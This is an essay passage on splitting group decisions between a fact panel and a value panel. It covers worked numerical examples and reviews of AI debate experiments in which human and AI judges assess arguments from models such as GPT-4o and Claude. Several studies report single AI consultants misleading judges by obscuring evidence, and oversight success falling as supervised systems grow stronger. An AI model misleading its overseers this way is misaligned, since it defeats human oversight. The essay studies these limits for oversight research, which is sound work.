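In a *two-panel debate*, debaters would argue to a *fact panel* about what is likely to happen, and its verdicts would supply the probabilities. They would argue to a *value panel* about how good each outcome would be, and its verdicts would supply the weights. A computer would then multiply each outcome's weight by its probability, add the results for each option, and pick the option with the highest total. This is separate pooling with different people supplying the probabilities and the weights. It suits the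 hydrologist and the residents of the valley because the hydrologist doesn't have to judge how good the outcomes are, and the residents don't have to estimate how likely they are.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier debate experiments. It mentions versions in which the debaters choose their own side, more than two AI systems take part, or the question is subjective. It mentions none with separate panels for facts and values, and its own experiments don't use separate panels either.

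### Bullets in Denver and bets on policy

People have tried this division of labor without AI. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they said were better at stopping someone from shooting back and less likely to ricochet. Critics, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the new bullets would cause worse injuries. A law was proposed that year to ban them (Denver Public Library, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police*, 1974). Both sides called on ballistics experts, and people argued for or against particular bullets without separating what a bullet should do from what each bullet did.

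In a study published in 1976, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated facts from values in a dispute over which bullet the police should use. They asked policymakers which effects of a bullet mattered and arrived at three: how well it stopped an attacker, how likely it was to injure someone seriously, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each effect. Hammond and Adelman weighted the three effects equally, combined the weights with the ratings, and recommended a bullet that both the police and the city council accepted.

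This was an easy test in one respect, because the recommended bullet was better than the standard one on all three counts and any positive weights would have ranked it higher. The study shows that separating facts from values can settle a muddled argument, but it leaves open what happens when the policymakers all want the same bullet because of factual beliefs that the experts reject.

In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) proposed a similar division for a whole government. Voters would say what they want, and elected representatives would oversee the measurement of national welfare. Speculators would bet on which policies would raise it, and the government would adopt the policies that the market favored. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson said that democracy handles information badly, so he would change how it does that but keep how it judges values. The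 economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs are so easy to separate.

Hanson's voters could all favor a policy that the market rejects, but a voter who thinks the market is wrong can bet against it and move the price at least a little. A value judge who thinks the fact panel is wrong can't influence its findings unless the designers provide a way to do so.

### Two judges who want the same policy

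Suppose a city is deciding whether to rebuild its old docks. Rebuilding would lead to a busy port (X) if shipping firms return (event E) and a quiet waterfront (Y) if they don't. The two judges on the value panel both rate leaving the docks alone at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Weight on X | Weight on Y | Judge's own probability of E | Judge's own rating of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
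| Judge 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |

Judge 1 wants a port and expects one, so the policy is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Judge 2 wants a quiet waterfront and expects one, which gives the same value, so both judges would rebuild.

The two-panel calculation leaves out what either judge expects. With equal weight on each judge, the pooled weights are 0.5 on X and 0.5 on Y. If the fact panel gives E a probability of q, the policy is worth 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 whatever q is. The fact panel's estimate therefore can't change the city's decision to leave the docks alone.

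Giving one judge more weight makes the decision depend on q again, but doesn't reliably preserve the agreement. If judge 1 has three-quarters of the weight, the pooled weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the city rebuilds only if q is above 0.75.

Now suppose the judges swap beliefs. Judge 1 still wants a port but thinks there is only a 10 percent chance of getting one, and judge 2 gives the quiet waterfront the same 10 percent chance. Each now rates the policy at 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and both would leave the docks alone. The value panel's weights and the fact panel's probability are unchanged, so the computer gives the policy 0.5 again, and this time its answer matches what both judges want.

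Changing the value of the status quo doesn't remove the error. If both judges rated the existing docks at 0.4, the city would rebuild in both cases, as the optimists want but against the pessimists' wishes. No formula can get both cases right from these inputs, because the inputs are identical. The same problem arose with Tom and Mary, but a rule there could have used everyone's probabilities, whereas here nobody has asked the value judges for theirs.

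### When the fact panel and a value judge disagree

The problem is general, although the docks example is symmetrical. Suppose the fact panel gives E a probability of 0.5, and judge 1 still gives it 0.9. A second proposal would enlarge a shipping museum that only judge 1 cares about and add a bench that only judge 2 cares about. Judge 1 values the enlargement at 0.3 if the ships return and at -0.7 if they don't. Judge 2 values the bench at 0.01 either way.

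Judge 1 expects the museum to be worth 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7, or +0.2, but it is worth −0.2 at the fact panel's probability. Both judges want the proposal, but if they have equal weight, Judge 1's loss of 0.2 outweighs Judge 2's gain of 0.01 and the city refuses. Changing the weights wouldn't prevent the conflict, because a smaller bench would bring it back, as new stakes did in the two-person bet.

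The disagreement can be small. If judge 1 gives E a probability of 0.51, a museum that gains 0.495 with the ships and loses 0.505 without them is worth +0.005 by judge 1's probability and −0.005 by the fact panel's. A bench worth 0.001 completes the example. If judge 1's probability is lower than the fact panel's, the same example works with a museum that does better without the ships.

If each value judge cares about something the others don't, the two panels will overrule some unanimous preference among the judges unless every judge with positive weight shares the fact panel's probability. If they all share it, the computer's total is a weighted sum of the judges' own expected utilities, so it respects any agreement among them.

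The fact panel is a belief dictator from outside the group, and a group with a belief dictator can respect every unanimous preference only if it also adopts the dictator's values. A two-panel debate usually can't do this, because the fact judges have no weight on values. It could do so only if some value judge held exactly the fact panel's probability and had all the weight.

### Opposing reasons and a rejected reason

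Overruling the two judges on the docks differs from overruling a panel that has its facts wrong. Suppose instead that both value judges want a port, with weights of 0.9 on X and 0.1 on Y, and both give E a probability of 0.9. They again rate the policy at 0.82. The fact panel hears the debate about shipping and puts the probability at only 0.3. The policy is then worth 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34, and the city leaves the docks alone.

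A fact panel is meant for cases like this. The value judges' only reason for rebuilding is that the ships will come, and people who have examined the question think the ships probably won't. If the fact panel had put the probability that they will come above 0.625, the city would have rebuilt. With the original judges, no finding about shipping could have changed the decision.

The shared-belief test that Gilboa and colleagues applied to financial trades distinguishes the two kinds of case. The two judges who want a port would both favor rebuilding at any shared probability above 0.625. In the original pair, judge 1 favors rebuilding only if the probability is above 0.625 and judge 2 only if it is below 0.375, so no shared probability would lead both to favor it.

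If, given the fact panel's probability, every judge would gain from the option they agree on, that option must win, because a weighted sum of gains is a gain. So when an agreement is overruled, either no single probability would lead all the judges to prefer the option, or the agreement depends on a probability that the fact panel rejects.

The second kind is easier to defend in principle but riskier in practice. When judges agree for opposing reasons, the organizers can tell that at least one of them is relying on a bad forecast, even if the organizers know nothing about ships. But the case for overruling judges who share a reason depends entirely on the fact panel being better informed than they are.

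### What happens if the value judges defer

The conflict disappears if the value judges adopt the fact panel's probability, q. Judge 1 then rates the policy at 0.1 + 0.8q, and judge 2 rates it at 0.9 − 0.8q.

| Fact panel's probability of E | Judge 1's rating | Judge 2's rating | Who still wants to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | Judge 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.34 | Judge 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
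| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Judge 2 |

The two ratings always add up to 1, so they can never both exceed 0.6. Deference therefore replaces the agreement with either a disagreement about values or, when q is between 0.375 and 0.625, an agreement to leave the docks alone. Using the pooled figure of 0.5 no longer overrides a preference that both judges share. Harsanyi's theorem applies here because everyone now has the same beliefs.

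Moving halfway toward the fact panel's probability doesn't change either judge's mind. If the panel says 0.5, judge 1 now gives E a probability of 0.7 and judge 2 gives it 0.3. Each then rates the policy at 0.66 and still wants to rebuild. Neither would change their mind without moving more than two-thirds of the way.

People may be slow to move that far. Kahan and Braman, two legal scholars, report that people disagree along racial, religious, regional and ideological lines about the facts on matters such as gun control and the death penalty, even after allowing for education. They cite evidence of such divisions even among experts in the relevant methods. If people trust factual claims more from someone who shares their values, a value judge may discount the findings of a fact panel that seems to hold opposing values.

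Deference also removes the conflict even when the fact panel is wrong. If every value judge adopts a badly mistaken probability, the two panels will agree on a bad policy. Whether the judges should defer depends on how well debate helps people find the truth.

### Debate before judges who already have opinions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on people with strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, and used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In each session, a judge said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, then questioned one or two AI advisers over three rounds before answering again. In 448 sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. The other 448 used *consultancy*, in which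 a single copy argued for one answer, and that answer was right about half the time.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% and 70.1% | 61.4% and 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% and 71.1% | 63.4% and 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% and 69.0% | 59.3% and 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and skeptical judges. Its lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges but only 4.7 points among skeptical ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

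The consultancy sessions may be the more useful part of the study for a two-panel debate, because a fact panel that announces its conclusion acts much like a single adviser. Of the judges who began with the wrong answer, 75 percent changed to the right one when the consultant was right, but 51 percent of those who began with the right answer gave it up when the consultant was wrong. Value judges who defer after hearing one side may therefore be responding as much to the disagreement itself as to the evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many errors in earlier consultancies with human judges arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

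Judges' reported confidence was a poor guide to how far to trust them. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. But reporting 50 percent every time would score 0.25, and reporting 70 percent confidence in every verdict after debate would have scored about 0.21, better than the judges did. A fact panel's past accuracy may be a better source of probabilities than its members' reported confidence.

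Carro and colleagues asked whether several judges do better than one. They ran five experiments with 507 people, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued the cases. The debates covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, and about half the judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

| Procedure for human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
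|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Letting the judges talk to one another after the debate did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. This supports having the members of a fact panel vote separately. Even the best of these procedures was wrong about a third of the time, so the results don't support complete deference to the panel. Judges who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right in 75 percent of cases, so a fact panel that used their stated confidence as its probabilities would be overconfident.

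### AI systems as fact judges

An organization with many factual questions to settle might want to use AI systems as its fact judges, but studies of AI judges have had mixed results. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges with humanlike personas were right 78.5 percent of the time, against 70.1 percent for people. Carro and colleagues found that, without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

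They also instructed AI judges to start from a true or a false general belief. Among judges given the false belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1 percent but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. I wouldn't read much into the low figures, because a model told to hold a false belief may stick to it because of the instruction. The results on group discussion are more worrying. In panels of three copies of the same model that had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 54 percent of the time, and judges in the majority only 5 percent. A unanimous verdict from such a panel may show little more than which view started with two votes. Discussion did raise the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from five models, from 58.3 to 64.3 percent.

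*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports 2026 experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal in which a stronger model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a second copy of it criticized the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with consultancy on five pairs of models. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 score, which gives equal importance to recognizing correct and incorrect answers, by 14 to 16 points on three pairs and made almost no difference on the other two.

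Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one case, a program had to build a tree from n points so that the sizes of all its branches added up to a given total. The judge had approved the program without a critic. But the program accepted any total of at least n, and the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge worked through the three-point case, where the smallest total is 5, saw that the program would wrongly accept 3, and rejected it.

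In the two pairs where debate failed, the judges tended to summarize the criticism instead of testing it. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B as the judge, the share of correct verdicts that involved real checking fell from 82 percent under consultancy to 31 percent under debate. In one case, the critic correctly found that a program failed when n was 0, but the judge rejected the objection because it wrongly assumed the program had a special rule for that input.

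These problems had answers that a computer could verify, and Elasky and colleagues say they don't know whether the results carry over to vaguer questions. A forecast about shipping differs from a programming problem because nobody can check it until years later. The gap between debaters and judges may also widen. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but success declined in all four as the supervised system became stronger.

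Value judges have good reason to defer to the fact panel when it has a record of accuracy on similar questions and its members checked the debaters' claims. The judges have less reason to defer if they know something relevant that the debaters never mentioned.

### How the two panels could work together

None of these experiments combined one panel's probabilities with another's value weights. The suggestions below are inferences from the arithmetic and from experiments on factual questions, so they need testing before anyone relies on them.

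The organizers should decide in advance whose unanimity counts. If the value judges are the people who will live beside the docks, their agreement has the authority that Nehring gave to shared self-interest. If they are a sample of citizens judging on everyone's behalf, it has less. A small panel can also be unanimous by chance. If 80 percent of a city wants to rebuild, three residents chosen at random will all want to rebuild about half the time, even if it's a bad idea. The preferences of the fact judges shouldn't count, because the design is meant to use their knowledge without giving them a say over values.

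The fact panel should report a probability instead of a winner, as Jeffrey advised scientists to do. *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (Mazur, 1981) discusses the *science court*, a proposal to have advocates argue technical disputes before judges who would rule only on the facts. Mazur points out that it is hard to prove that something has no effect. An opponent of apple juice might claim that drinking five gallons a year is harmful, and its supporters would struggle to prove otherwise. The verdict may then depend on which side has the burden of proof.

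Choosing where to put that burden involves values. Douglas, in *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, argues that experts have a responsibility to consider the consequences of error when they make empirical claims. That may be right for an expert who advises the public directly, but in a two-panel debate it would count the same harm twice, once when the fact judges demand more evidence and again when the value judges weight the outcomes. Suppose the fact judges think E is 80 percent likely but won't declare it true below 95 percent. If the computer then treats E as false, the policy scores 0.1 by judge 1's weights instead of the correct 0.74.

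If a policy depends on several facts, the fact panel should also keep each judge's answers together, because deciding each fact separately can produce a conclusion that none of its judges accepts.

Each value judge should state a probability and a preference between the actual options, along with their weights. The computer doesn't need the probability or the preference to calculate its total, but without them nobody can tell the optimists from the pessimists in the docks example, or know whether the result goes against a unanimous preference. The organizers shouldn't use the recorded probabilities to adjust how much each judge counts. That would create a version of Critch's machine, in which the better forecaster's wishes gradually count for more.

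The value judges should then hear the fact panel's findings and answer again. Because a single adviser easily misled people in the COVID-19 study, the judges should see the strongest arguments on both sides as well as the panel's conclusion. They should give their second answers privately, since judges who discuss a question may join the majority. The organizers can tell the judges that they are free to disagree with the findings, because the purpose is to learn whether the agreement survives, not to obtain consent.

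If all the value judges still prefer an option that the calculation rejects, the organizers should send the decision to a reviewer before anyone acts on it. The reviewer's response should depend on why the judges disagree with the calculation.

| What the records show | What the reviewer could do |
|---|---|
| No shared probability would lead all the judges to prefer the option | Show the judges one another's probabilities, and ask whether they still want it |
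| Some shared probability would, but the fact panel's would not | Ask the judges what they know, and have the fact panel check it |
| The judges accept the fact panel's probability but still want the option | Ask what their weights leave out |

The first row describes the original judges. Reopening the debate about ships would be pointless, since no answer could satisfy both of them. But judge 1 may not know that judge 2 supports the docks only because judge 2 expects the port to fail. Judge 1 may think differently about a joint decision after learning this.

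In the second row, the value judges may have evidence that the debaters missed. For example, residents might know that a shipping firm has already rented an office. Like the objection about the tree, this is a specific claim that the fact panel can verify, and it could justify a higher probability. If the residents are confident but have no evidence, the reviewer has little reason to set the findings aside.

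The third row points to a fault in the weights. If judge 1 accepts a probability of 0.5, the policy is worth 0.5 under the stated weights, less than 0.6. A judge who still wants to rebuild must care about something besides the port and the waterfront, such as the construction jobs. The debate about values should have included it.

Unanimous dissent by the value panel should lead to a review, not an automatic reversal. If unanimity were enough to overturn the result, a debater who had lost the factual argument would have an incentive to repeat it to the value judges, who might be easier to convince. The fact panel would then decide only the cases in which the value judges disagreed with one another.
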